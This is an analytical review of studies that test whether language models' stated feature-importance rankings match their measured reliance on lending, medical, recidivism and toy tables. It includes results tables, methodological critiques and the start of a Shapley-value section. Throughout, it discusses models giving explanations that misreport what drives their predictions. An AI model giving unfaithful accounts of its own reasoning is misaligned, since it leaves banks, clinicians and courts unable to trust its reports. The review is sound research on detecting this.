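Deleting columns one at a time is one way to test an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for assigning importance to features, lists several non-equivalent tests of faithfulness. A common one removes all the top-ranked features together and measures how much the model's prediction drops. Another keeps only those features and removes the rest. Both tests track the model's prediction, while Li and colleagues track its accuracy.

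### Accuracy with a deduction for format errors

A model that returns 60 predictions for 100 patients has failed at part of the task, even if all 60 are correct. Li and colleagues measure this with a length score,

Len-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Here *P* is the share of the returned predictions that have a row to match, and *R* is the share of the rows that received a prediction. If a model returns 50 predictions for 100 rows, *P* is 1, *R* is 0.5 and the length score is 0.67. Returning 200 predictions for 100 rows gives the same score, with *P* and *R* swapped. Penalized accuracy then subtracts points for a wrong length and for labels that do not exist:

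penalized accuracy = accuracy − 0.5 × (1 − Len-F1) − 0.5 × (share of invalid labels).

The deduction can be large. On COMPAS without examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 0.816 but a length score of only 0.510, so its penalized accuracy was 0.816 − 0.5 × 0.490 = 0.571. The same deduction lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score on breast cancer from 0.729 to 0.348. Labeled examples improved both the format and the predictions. Averaged over the 15 datasets, the best penalized accuracy by any model was 0.15 higher with examples than without.

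The results below use ordinary accuracy, because a lender could fix a list of the wrong length without changing any of the model's judgments. Each accuracy cell gives the zero-shot percentage, then the few-shot percentage. The published tables give one Self-Faith value per model and dataset, without labeling it as zero-shot or few-shot.

An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least that far from zero if the two rankings were unrelated. Models that gave everyone the same answer in the zero-shot test scored 50% on five of the seven tables and 70.8% on the breast cancer table.

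### Lending

| Model | German Credit, accuracy | Self-Faith | Give Me Some Credit, accuracy | Self-Faith | HELOC, accuracy | Self-Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.0 / 88.9 | 0.14 | 79.0 / 75.0 | −0.15 | 67.0 / 61.5 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 66.0 / 77.8 | −0.18 | 55.0 / 91.7 | 0.24 | 65.0 / 88.5 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 49.0 / 44.4 | 0.26 | 83.0 / 54.2 | 0.60 | 51.0 / – | −0.005 |
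| Gemma 1B | 49.0 / 55.6 | 0.25 | 48.0 / 41.7 | – | 49.0 / 46.2 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.0 / 44.4 | 0.16 | 44.0 / 50.0 | −0.08 | 50.0 / 88.5 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.0 / 77.8 | 0.34 | 50.0 / 50.0 | 0.11 | 0.0 / 3.8 | −0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0 / 22.2 | 0.59* | 47.0 / 50.0 | 0.22 | 50.0 / 46.2 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.0 / 33.3 | −0.16 | 48.0 / 50.0 | −0.43 | 50.0 / 3.8 | 0.46* |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.0 / 22.2 | −0.05 | 57.0 / 50.0 | 0.21 | 64.0 / 53.8 | −0.17 |

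On German Credit, Llama 3 8B was the only model whose stated ranking clearly matched its removal ranking. Its accuracy was 50% without examples and 22.2% with them. The most accurate models in the zero-shot and few-shot tests, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had Self-Faith values close to zero. Gemini's accuracy nearly doubled with examples, although the few-shot test set appears to have been very small.

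The Give Me Some Credit results offer some support for a link between accuracy and faithfulness. DeepSeek-Llama 8B had both the highest zero-shot accuracy and the highest Self-Faith, though its Self-Faith of 0.60 covers so few features that the p-value is 0.12. Gemini's accuracy was only four points lower, at 79.0%, but its Self-Faith was slightly negative. A bank that compared the two models only on accuracy would miss the large difference in how well their stated rankings fit their behavior.

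On HELOC, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemma 4B tied for the best few-shot accuracy at 88.5%, with Self-Faith values of −0.23 and 0.14 respectively. Mistral 7B had a significant positive Self-Faith value, but without examples it did no better than always giving the same answer, and with examples it got almost nothing right. Gemma 1B's perfect 1.00 is not good evidence that the model is truthful, because it has no p-value, which the paper attributes to missing or degenerate rankings.

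### Medicine

| Model | Pima Diabetes, accuracy | Self-Faith | Framingham Heart, accuracy | Self-Faith | Breast Cancer, accuracy | Self-Faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8 / 82.0 | 0.43 | 55.0 / 50.0 | 0.66* | 65.0 / 58.9 | −0.61 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 45.2 / 39.0 | −0.10 | 64.0 / 70.0 | 0.50 | 72.9 / 73.2 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 50.0 / 57.0 | 0.95* | 51.0 / 60.0 | 0.12 | 69.7 / 55.4 | 0.81* |
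| Gemma 1B | 19.6 / 37.0 | −0.43 | 51.0 / 45.0 | 0.04 | 70.8 / 71.4 | −1.00* |
| Gemma 4B | 2.0 / 42.0 | 0.33 | 48.0 / 65.0 | −0.15 | 0.0 / 71.4 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.2 / – | −0.39 | 50.0 / 60.0 | 0.39 | 70.8 / 10.7 | −0.93* |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6 / 43.0 | −0.38 | 45.0 / 65.0 | 0.03 | 70.4 / 73.2 | −0.18 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.2 / 51.0 | −0.40 | 50.0 / 60.0 | −0.20 | 69.0 / 3.6 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.8 / 58.0 | −0.43 | 42.0 / 35.0 | 0.05 | 22.4 / 67.9 | 0.33 |

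Gemini's Self-Faith varied widely across the medical datasets. On Framingham Heart it was 0.66 (p = 0.008), the highest of any model on that dataset, but Gemini's accuracy there was only 55.0% without examples and 50.0% with them, about what always giving the same answer would score. On diabetes, Gemini was the most accurate model by a wide margin, but its Self-Faith was lower, at 0.43. On breast cancer its Self-Faith was −0.61, so the high score on the heart data was no reason to trust Gemini's stated factors on the cancer data.

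On Framingham Heart, GPT-4.1-mini had the best accuracy, and its Self-Faith of 0.50 just missed significance (p = 0.06). This is the closest any model came in the medical results to combining accurate predictions with faithful explanations, though 64% to 70% is still modest accuracy for a medical prediction.

DeepSeek-Llama 8B had the highest Self-Faith on diabetes, 0.95, though it was right about half the time. It predicted only one of the two possible answers on the full table, both with and without examples, and Self-Faith means little for a constant answer. The score therefore doesn't show that the model was like Model C in the earlier lending example, which decided by housing alone and truthfully named housing.

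The breast cancer table has the same difficulty. Gemma 1B and Llama 3 3B scored 70.8% by predicting "no recurrence" for everyone, and their Self-Faith values were −1.00 and −0.93. Gemma 1B had listed only three of the nine features. GPT-4.1-mini had the best zero-shot accuracy, 72.9%, about two points above the constant answer. Li and colleagues use it as their example of an accurate but unfaithful model because its Self-Faith was only 0.22, but the example would be more convincing if its lead over the constant answer were larger.

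### Recidivism

| Model | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, few-shot | Self-Faith | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.6% | 71.6% | −0.58 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.8% | 50.0% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 50.2% | 40.9% | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 1B | 50.2% | 50.0% | −0.45 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 4B | 50.0% | 1.1% | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 3B | 50.0% | 1.1% | −0.09 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 51.1% | 0.03 | 0.93 |
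| Mistral 7B | 0.6% | 50.0% | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.0% | 51.1% | −0.45 | 0.19 |

The study's sharpest contrast between accuracy and faithfulness came on COMPAS. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that beat chance, and it had the lowest Self-Faith of the nine. The features it ranked highly tended to be the ones whose removal hurt its performance least. A court that picked the most accurate model would have picked the one whose stated ranking was furthest from its measured reliance. The p-value of 0.08 leaves a fair chance that the true relationship is weaker, but the result doesn't support treating accuracy as a sign of faithfulness.

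Mistral 7B was at the other extreme, with zero-shot accuracy of 0.6% and Self-Faith of 0.88. Its length score was 0.016, which means it returned far from the requested number of predictions. If the removal runs started from 0.6% accuracy, deleting a column could have lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The 0.88 is therefore weak evidence of how the model judges defendants.

This version of the table includes the COMPAS tool's own risk score and the matching verbal label. A language model could do fairly well by repeating them, but that would probably not be enough to explain Gemini's 81.6% accuracy, since COMPAS's predictions were correct about 65% of the time in Dressel and Farid's comparison, though on a different sample.

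### Flowers and robots

One might expect a model to be both accurate and faithful on tables with clearer rules. In the iris table, four measurements identify three species of flower fairly reliably. Gemini classified 78.7% of the flowers correctly without examples and all of them with examples, and its Self-Faith was 0.80. With four features, that score means the importance ranking Gemini stated and the ranking found by removing features differed only by one swap of adjacent features. Li and colleagues cite this as an example of a model being both accurate and faithful.

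GPT-4.1-mini had the same Self-Faith on the same table, with an accuracy of 48.7% without examples and 66.7% with them. The researchers classify it as inaccurate and faithful. Without examples, the two models' accuracy differed by 30 points despite their equal Self-Faith.

On MONK-1, where a robot's class depends only on head shape, body shape and jacket color, Gemini's Self-Faith was 0.94. However, no model's accuracy exceeded 75.9%, and only accuracy above 83.3% would prove by itself that a model uses all three features. Llama 3 3B, which was 50.0% accurate without examples, had a Self-Faith of −0.94.

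### Rankings that follow the data

A model's stated ranking could describe the table well even if it disagrees with the model's behavior. To check this, Li and colleagues also rank the features without a language model, using *normalized mutual information* (NMI), which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the outcome. NMI ranges from 0, when the feature gives no information about the outcome, to 1, when each determines the other.

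The invented loan table with two yes-or-no features illustrates the NMI scale. Half of the 100 borrowers defaulted, so without any features the uncertainty about one borrower is 1 bit, as for a coin toss. Among borrowers with late payments, 80% defaulted, and among the others 20% did. Knowing about late payments reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, which gives an NMI of 0.28. In most of the real tables, individual features are weaker predictors. The average NMI was 0.047 on Pima Diabetes, 0.027 on COMPAS and 0.006 on German Credit.

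Besides Self-Faith, this gives two more correlations, one between the stated and NMI rankings and one between the removal and NMI rankings.

| Dataset | Model | Stated and removal (Self-Faith) | Stated and data | Removal and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima Diabetes | GPT-4.1-mini | −0.10 | 0.91* | −0.33 |
| Pima Diabetes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | 0.98* | 0.57 |
| Pima Diabetes | DeepSeek-Llama 8B | 0.95* | −0.29 | −0.29 |
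| Breast Cancer | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.22 | 0.78* | 0.00 |
| Framingham Heart | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66* | 0.57* | 0.06 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.15 | 0.76* | 0.13 |
| HELOC | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.70* | 0.28 |
| German Credit | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| COMPAS | Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.58 | 0.03 | −0.21 |

GPT-4.1-mini's ranking of features on Pima Diabetes is plausible but does not describe the model's behavior. The features most strongly associated with diabetes in this table are glucose, body mass index and age. The model's stated ranking matches the order in the data almost perfectly, and a doctor would probably find it sensible. But the ranking has essentially no relationship to what happened when the researchers removed the columns. The model was also right less than half the time, so it produced a good list of risk factors without being able to apply them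 to the patients in the prompt.

This pattern is common among the stronger models. Gemini's stated rankings followed the data closely on diabetes, Give Me Some Credit and HELOC, but its Self-Faith was much lower on all three. The ranking prompt may have encouraged this, since the models were shown the outcomes and asked what predicts them. General medical and financial knowledge would also have helped the models match the data.

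Li and colleagues write that stated rankings "consistently" fit the data better than removal rankings do, but this overstates their results. On German Credit, Gemini's removal ranking had a correlation of 0.39 with the data, while its stated ranking had a correlation of −0.02. Mistral 7B's removal ranking also fit better on COMPAS, with a correlation of 0.29 compared with 0.10 for its stated ranking. In both tables, the most accurate model's stated ranking resembled neither the data nor the model's own behavior.

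### The conclusions Li and colleagues draw

The researchers conclude that models "can be accurate yet globally unfaithful", and that their stated reasons often don't match the factors driving their predictions. They say current models more often explain like statisticians, citing plausible correlations, than act like professionals, who rely consistently on the factors that govern a case. Only a few model and dataset pairs combined accuracy with stable reliance on relevant features. The researchers call for testing the pattern across many decisions, alongside the usual checks of single answers and reasoning steps. They suggest that further training or work with human experts might better align models' reasons and decisions.

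A few good examples are enough to show that accurate models can be unfaithful, and Gemini on COMPAS and on Give Me Some Credit are reasonable candidates. To know whether more accurate models tend to be more faithful, we would need to measure how strongly accuracy and faithfulness are related overall. Li and colleagues do not calculate this, though they plot penalized accuracy against Self-Faith for every dataset and describe the two as diverging for many pairs.

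They report significant faithfulness for Gemma 4B on the census table and for DeepSeek-Llama 8B on Give Me Some Credit and MONK-1, but the correlation they cite compares the removal ranking with the data. A model can rely on the most informative features and still misreport which features it relies on. On MONK-1, for example, DeepSeek-Llama 8B's removal ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the data, while its Self-Faith was 0.20.

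The same distinction applies to Li and colleagues' claim that models often give correct answers for the wrong reasons. A low Self-Faith shows that a model's list does not match its behavior, but the error may be entirely in the list. GPT-4.1-mini could have judged cancer patients by their lymph nodes, as an oncologist might, and named other features first. The correlation of 0.00 between its removal ranking and the data is better evidence that it relied on the wrong features, and this correlation does not depend on what the model said about itself.

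## How far the feature-removal results can be trusted

Li and colleagues infer from a low Self-Faith score that a model misstates what drives its decisions. This inference holds only if the stated ranking describes the model's own decisions and the removal ranking measures what the model relied on. Both conditions are doubtful, and the published scores suggest that some of the models were not judging cases individually.

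### What the ranking prompt asks

In the paper's definition, the stated ranking lists the features that the model believes "were most influential for its decision". But the model is asked what predicts the outcome, "according to your general understanding of the dataset", and the prompt does not mention the model's own predictions.

Suppose a loan officer has based her decisions on income all year. Someone asks her what predicts default among the bank's borrowers, and she correctly answers late payments. That question was about the borrowers, and only a question about her own decisions could show whether she misreports them.

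Self-Faith, as Li and colleagues measure it, therefore tests whether a model's predictions follow the factors it considers important in the field. This is useful to know, because a bank would want a model to apply the factors it names. But a mismatch may only mean that the model gave a good answer about the field in general, rather than about its own predictions. A fairer test would have the model make its predictions, ask which features it used for them, and compare that list with the general one. If the two lists were identical, the original criticism would stand.

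### Changed decisions that cancel out

Suppose a bank deletes the income column and reruns a model on 100 old loans. Fifteen answers that were right become wrong and fifteen others are corrected, so accuracy stays the same and the removal score for income is zero. Yet the model changed 30 of its 100 decisions, so it relied on income a good deal.

With two possible outcomes, every changed decision is either a right answer lost or a wrong answer corrected. The removal score is the difference between these two numbers divided by the number of cases, whereas reliance is better measured by their sum. If the changes fall on right and wrong answers in proportion to how common each is, then

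removal score = share of decisions changed × (2 × accuracy − 1).

The table applies this to 100 cases in which deleting a column always changes 20 decisions.

| Accuracy with all columns | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 points |
| 65% | 13 | 7 | 6 points |
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 12 points |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 20 points |

All four models rely on the column equally, but the measured effect grows with accuracy. Chance also affects the score. When 20 decisions change and each is equally likely to become right or wrong, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so the removal ranking for a model at 50% accuracy is mostly noise. A stated ranking can match noise only by luck, so the measure can detect a truthful ranking only when the model predicts well. Counting changed decisions would avoid this problem and would not require the recorded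 outcomes.

### Decisions that change with the table's layout

Such cancellation is common. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, rewrote tables without altering their content and checked which decisions changed. They tested three large language models, including GPT-6 Luna, and four "decision models", a new kind of language model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On 3,481 rows from ten public datasets, each model changed 32% to 43% of its classifications under at least one of six kinds of rewrite. Overall performance changed by less than a point for some models and by at most seven points for others. The researchers explain that the changes were in borderline cases, which the models got right about as often as wrong.

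Writing a row as a list, as sentences or in another format changed 12–21% of each model's decisions, and shuffling or reversing the columns changed 15–23%. For the models with public weights, changing the format had about ten times the effect of resending the identical request. Deleting a column removes information, but it also shortens each row and shifts the columns that follow, so some of the decisions that change after a deletion would probably have changed if the researcher had only moved the column. Li and colleagues have no control that moves columns without deleting them, and they ran their models at a setting that allows slight random variation between runs.

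A removal test could compare each deletion with several harmless rewrites and count only the effect beyond what the rewrites cause. It could also track the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the quarter of row classifications in which the decision model Jev was most confident, only 0.9% changed under any rewrite of the table. A drop in one of these high probabilities after a deletion would be a more sensitive sign of reliance on the deleted feature than a change in accuracy. Confidence was a poorer guide for Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary language model, which changed 26.8% of its most confident classifications.

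In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested language models on loan data from Ghana, Germany and the United States and found that the format they used to write out the table as text significantly affected both performance and fairness. Some formats gave better predictions but larger disparities between groups. Li and colleagues used one format throughout, so their Self-Faith values may not hold for a bank that describes each applicant in a paragraph.

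### Columns that duplicate each other

Deleting one column reveals little if another column holds the same information. In the COMPAS data, for example, the risk score also appears as a verbal label. The other datasets have related columns too. Give Me Some Credit counts payments 30–59 days late and payments 90 days late separately, and the Framingham table records both systolic blood pressure and whether the patient has hypertension.

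Redundant features can bring Self-Faith close to zero even when a model ranks its features truthfully. Suppose a model ranks ten features in the order in which it relies on them, and the top two are copies of each other. Deleting either one changes nothing, because the model can get the same information from the other. Both therefore fall to the bottom of the removal ranking, and the remaining eight features each move up two places. The squared differences add up to 2 × 64 + 8 × 4 = 160, so Self-Faith is 1 − 960/990 = 0.03.

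Gemini 2.5 Pro's Self-Faith value of −0.58 on COMPAS could be partly due to the overlap between the risk score and its label. If Gemini listed these two features first and relied on them, deleting only one would leave the other to support the same prediction, making an accurate answer look false. Deleting both together would avoid this, but the published Self-Faith values come from single deletions.

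### Tiny test sets and answers that ran on

Holding back 20% of German Credit for the few-shot test would leave 200 loans to predict, but the models were probably tested on only nine. Every reported accuracy on this dataset, including 22.2%, 55.6%, 77.8% and 88.9%, is a multiple of one ninth. Gemini's 88.9% is therefore probably eight right answers out of nine, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. Similar arithmetic suggests about 20 test cases for Framingham Heart, 24 for Give Me Some Credit, 26 for HELOC, 56 for breast cancer, 88 for COMPAS and 100 for diabetes.

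The zero-shot tests were larger, with 100 cases for most of the lending and heart results and 500 for diabetes and COMPAS. On 100 cases, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five points. The paper does not specify whether the removal runs included labeled examples, which would affect the number of test cases, and the sample prompt it prints for those runs repeats the ranking prompt. If deleting a column from COMPAS changes one decision in five, the standard error of the removal score is about 2 points with 500 defendants and about 5 points with 88. Gemini's removal scores on COMPAS had a standard deviation of 6 points, so they could be informative with 500 defendants but would be hard to tell from noise with 88.

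The length scores also fall when a model returns too many predictions, which some models appear to have done. Llama 3 8B scored 0.137 on German Credit (100 cases), 0.337 on breast cancer (277) and 0.536 on COMPAS (500). All three scores fit an output of about 1,365 labels. The model probably kept printing labels until it reached the study's limit of 8,192 tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Several other open models had the same scores. GPT-4.1-mini apparently printed about 2,050 labels on each of the breast cancer, diabetes and COMPAS tables, and Gemini about 1,460 for the 500 COMPAS defendants.

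Li and colleagues scored only as many labels as there were cases, but if a model has lost track of the rows, those labels don't show how it judges patients or defendants. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on diabetes was 45.2%, and its macro-F1, a measure that gives both outcomes equal weight, was 0.311. Half the patients were diabetic, so these figures imply that the model gave the same answer for 476 of 500 patients and was wrong about the other 24. Since it barely distinguished between patients, there was hardly any decision-making that its stated ranking of diabetes risk factors could misdescribe.

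Outputs that stopped early cause the opposite problem. Mistral 7B's accuracy of 0.6% and length score of 0.016 on COMPAS are consistent with the model giving only four answers, three of them right, and the 496 missing answers being counted as wrong.

### Chance agreement over short lists

The paper reports 132 of the 135 possible Self-Faith values (nine models on 15 datasets) and gives p-values for 130 of them. Sixteen of those p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the stated rankings were all unrelated to the removal rankings, six or seven would be expected to fall below it by chance.

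Three of the sixteen correlations are perfect (1 or −1), but each is based on only three features because the model listed no others. Two random orders of three items agree perfectly one time in six and are exactly reversed just as often, so the p-value should be about 0.33, not the printed 0.000. Of the remaining thirteen correlations, eight are positive and five negative.

The five negative correlations are hard to interpret as misreporting. A model whose reports were unrelated to the features it relied on would score around zero, while a strongly negative score would require a rather specific error, naming the features in reverse order of importance. One of the five is Llama 3 3B's −0.94 on MONK-1, the table of imaginary robots. The standard deviation of its removal scores was 0.00 to two decimal places, so the correlation reflects little more than how ties were broken.

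The paper's example of an accurate and faithful model comes from the iris dataset, which has only four features. A random ranking of those features would score 0.8 or higher for faithfulness one time in six. Gemini scored 0.80, but so did Mistral 7B, which identified only 32% of the flowers correctly. Guessing among the three species would give 33%.

### Memorized tables

A model that has memorized a public table can recall an outcome without weighing any features. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested for this by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 part of a data file and asking for the rest word for word. The tests covered the opening rows, rows from random positions, and single values that would be almost impossible to guess. Both models reproduced parts of the Pima Diabetes table. GPT-4 could complete random rows, so the researchers concluded that it had essentially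 memorized the whole table. For the census income table, they found memorization only of the opening rows.

The models knew the column names in the HELOC data but could not reproduce any rows, perhaps because FICO, which owns the data, requires users to register before downloading them. The researchers did not test COMPAS.

Bordt and colleagues tested how memorization affects accuracy by altering digits that had no bearing on the outcome and rewording column names and values. These changes lowered average accuracy by six points on memorized datasets and made no difference on new ones. The models still did reasonably well on the new datasets, which suggests that most of their accuracy came from general knowledge and the examples in the prompt.

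A model's failure to reproduce a table word for word is weak evidence that it has never seen the table. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice questions, including some in which the model had to pick the genuine row from five, four of which had altered values. They found signs of earlier exposure to four of eight public datasets, including cases that word-for-word tests missed. A model counted as exposed if it did significantly better than random guessing. This is a low threshold, because knowing which values usually go together would also help a model do better than chance. The eight datasets included Pima Diabetes and a credit table, but not COMPAS.

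Few researchers check whether the model saw the dataset during training. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reports that none of the five papers it examined had done so. One of the five, by Hegselmann and colleagues, used German Credit. Li and colleagues report no check either. Their prompts name the dataset and tell the model to rely "solely on your pre-trained knowledge", which could encourage it to recall memorized data.

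Memorization would distort Self-Faith as well as accuracy. If a model has memorized a patient's eight measurements and outcome, it can probably still reproduce the outcome when the researcher deletes any one measurement. Every removal score would then stay close to zero.

### Whether 81.6% on COMPAS is believable

Gemini's zero-shot predictions were correct for 408 of 500 COMPAS defendants, or 82%. The COMPAS tool is 65% accurate, and Dressel and Farid's two-feature formula is 67% accurate. At 67%, Gemini would have classified about 335 defendants correctly, seven standard errors fewer, so luck can't explain the difference.

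With labeled examples, Gemini classified 63 of 88 defendants correctly (71.6%). That is within one standard error of 67%, so it is unsurprising. The zero-shot figure needs another explanation. Gemini might have memorized some of the records, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Another possibility is leakage, where a column carries information about the outcome that nobody would have had at the time of the prediction. The paper lists 25 features for COMPAS, but the p-values and the shares of features that models named fit rankings of only ten. Among the features whose association with the outcome is reported, the COMPAS score itself is the most informative, so none of them is likely to be the outcome under another name. But if the prediction prompts contained all 25 columns, one of the others could have revealed the outcome, and the removal test would not have detected it. The scoring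 may also be wrong, since Gemini's output was nearly three times the requested length.

If Gemini did recall the outcomes, it would be a clear case of an accurate model whose stated factors had little to do with its answers. A court could learn nothing from that accuracy about new defendants, whose outcomes no model can have memorized. Changing irrelevant digits in the records, as Bordt and colleagues did, would be an easy way to test whether Gemini recalled the outcomes.

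### Accuracy and Self-Faith compared across models

The correlations below measure how closely accuracy and Self-Faith are related. They are this reference's own calculations from the scores that Li and colleagues published. For each dataset, they compare the models' ranking by zero-shot accuracy with their ranking by Self-Faith, using average ranks for ties.

| Dataset | Models | Correlation between accuracy and Self-Faith |
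|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 9 | −0.63 |
| German Credit | 9 | −0.35 |
| Breast Cancer | 9 | −0.28 |
| HELOC | 8 | −0.05 |
| Pima Diabetes | 9 | 0.23 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 8 | 0.36 |
| Framingham Heart | 9 | 0.62 |

The calculation leaves out Gemma 1B on Give Me Some Credit, where it has no Self-Faith value, and on HELOC, where its value is based on only two features and could only have been 1 or −1. To be statistically significant, a correlation must reach about 0.70 in either direction with nine models, or about 0.74 with eight. None of the seven correlations is significant, and their average is −0.01.

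Removing a single model can change these correlations a lot. Without Mistral 7B, which answered for only about four defendants, the COMPAS correlation weakens from −0.63 to −0.47. Without Gemma 1B, which listed three of nine features, the breast cancer correlation weakens from −0.28 to −0.12.

The correlation is positive on three of the tables with clearer rules, at 0.30 on iris, 0.58 on MONK-1 and 0.17 on MONK-2. One would expect a stronger correlation where the features determine the outcome. But these results are not significant either, and on MONK-1 seven of the nine models had accuracies between 49.8% and 53.5%, so their ranking by accuracy is largely due to chance.

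For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and Self-Faith across the seven lending, medical and recidivism tables is −0.32. It becomes 0.00 when accuracy is measured as the margin over always giving the same answer, a change that matters mainly for breast cancer. The relationship is unreliable because it disappears under a reasonable change in the definition of accuracy.

### The pairs with usable accuracy

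Much of the trouble comes from models that did no better than a constant answer, so it makes sense to look separately at the models that did better. The seven tables cover 63 model-dataset pairs, and the model's zero-shot accuracy exceeded that of a constant answer by more than two standard errors in only nine of them.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Self-Faith |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, COMPAS | 81.6% | −0.58 |
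| GPT-4.1-mini, HELOC | 65.0% | −0.23 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, German Credit | 66.0% | −0.18 |
| Qwen3 8B, HELOC | 64.0% | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Give Me Some Credit | 79.0% | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HELOC | 67.0% | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pima Diabetes | 75.8% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Framingham Heart | 64.0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B, Give Me Some Credit | 83.0% | 0.60 |

The average Self-Faith is 0.05 for these nine pairs and 0.04 for the other pairs after excluding the same two Gemma 1B results. By this measure, accurate models' stated rankings did not fit their behavior any better than those of inaccurate models.

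GPT-4.1-mini's result on HELOC is probably the best counterexample to the claim that accuracy guarantees faithfulness. The model returned the right number of predictions, and Bordt and colleagues found no memorized rows in HELOC, at least for older GPT models. Its ranking covers 23 features, so chance affects the agreement less than it does on tables with fewer features. A rough 95% interval for its Self-Faith runs from −0.59 to 0.20, which excludes close agreement between the stated and removal rankings. The interval does not account for noise in the removal scores or overlap among the credit measures, both of which could hide some real agreement.

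The case is enough to show that an accurate model's list of important features can be a poor guide to which columns its performance depends on. Nine models are too few to settle whether accuracy makes faithfulness somewhat more likely, since reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 independent models. A bank would need a likelihood ratio to treat accuracy as evidence of faithfulness, and it cannot get one from these data.

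## Shapley-value audits on financial and clinical tables

Shapley values handle duplicate columns better than feature removal does, because they average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. In a model audit, the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction.

### Dividing the credit between two features

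Suppose a model gives these probabilities of default for an applicant with late payments and a low income.

| Features the model knows | Probability of default |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| Low income | 40% |
| Late payments | 60% |
| Both | 80% |

If late payments are added first, they raise the probability by 30 points and income then adds 20. If income is added first, it raises the probability by 10 points and late payments then add 40. Averaging over the two orders gives late payments a Shapley value of 35 points and income 15. The two values add up to 50 points, the full rise from 30% to 80%.

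With more features, the calculation is the same:

Shapley value of feature *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(earlier features and *i*) − *v*(earlier features)],

where *v* is the model's output when it knows only those features. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, list the properties that single out this formula. Two features that contribute equally to every combination get equal values, and a feature that never changes the output gets zero. If two models' outputs are added together, so are their Shapley values.

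Now suppose the table also has a copy of the late-payments column. Feature removal would give both copies a score of zero. Shapley values divide the credit between them, so income, late payments and the copy get 16.7 points each. The late-payments column drops from a clear first place to a three-way tie, even though the model's predictions have not changed. Kumar and colleagues derive the general case and point out that two fairness audits of the same model could differ because one counted a duplicated feature once and the other counted it twice.

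### Estimating Shapley values by repeated prompting

To find out what a language model predicts without a feature, researchers have to change the prompt. In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn that marking information as "unknown" may itself lead a model to overestimate someone's risk of a disease. For tables, they instead fill the gaps with the values of a reference person, such as a 40-year-old man without hypertension. The Shapley value for an age of 79 then measures how being 79 rather than 40 affects the prediction.

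Another approach fills in missing feature values from several background cases and averages the results. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used five background profiles, each summarizing a cluster of similar cases. A loan application with 21 features has more than two million combinations of known and unknown features, so they sampled four random orders of the features. For each order and profile, they started with the profile's values and switched them one by one to the applicant's. This takes 22 prompts, one for the starting row and one for each feature, so each applicant requires 4 × 22 × 5 = 440 calls to the model.

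For 250 cases, this comes to 110,000 calls per model and dataset. The researchers put the study's total at about 1.32 million, but the true number may be nearly twice that because their rule for choosing the number of orders assumes about 42 evaluations per order instead of 22. Even with this many calls, four orders give only a rough estimate for any one applicant. The estimates are more useful for finding patterns across many cases.

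### Stated and measured directions in three financial tasks

In this December 2025 study, AlMarri and colleagues tested four small open models without giving them labeled examples. The models had to predict which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, which of about 79,000 personal loans would be repaid, and which of 23,001 finance workers in Hong Kong would fail to renew their licenses within a month.

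Only 3.9% of the companies went bankrupt, so a model that always predicted survival would be 96.1% accurate. The researchers therefore had the models give probabilities of bankruptcy and calculated the *ROC-AUC*, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two bankrupt companies got probabilities of 70% and 30%, and three surviving companies got 60%, 20% and 10%. There are six ways to pair a bankrupt company with a surviving one, and the bankrupt company has the higher probability in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A model that gives every company the same probability scores 0.5, and one that tends to rank the companies the wrong way round scores below 0.5.

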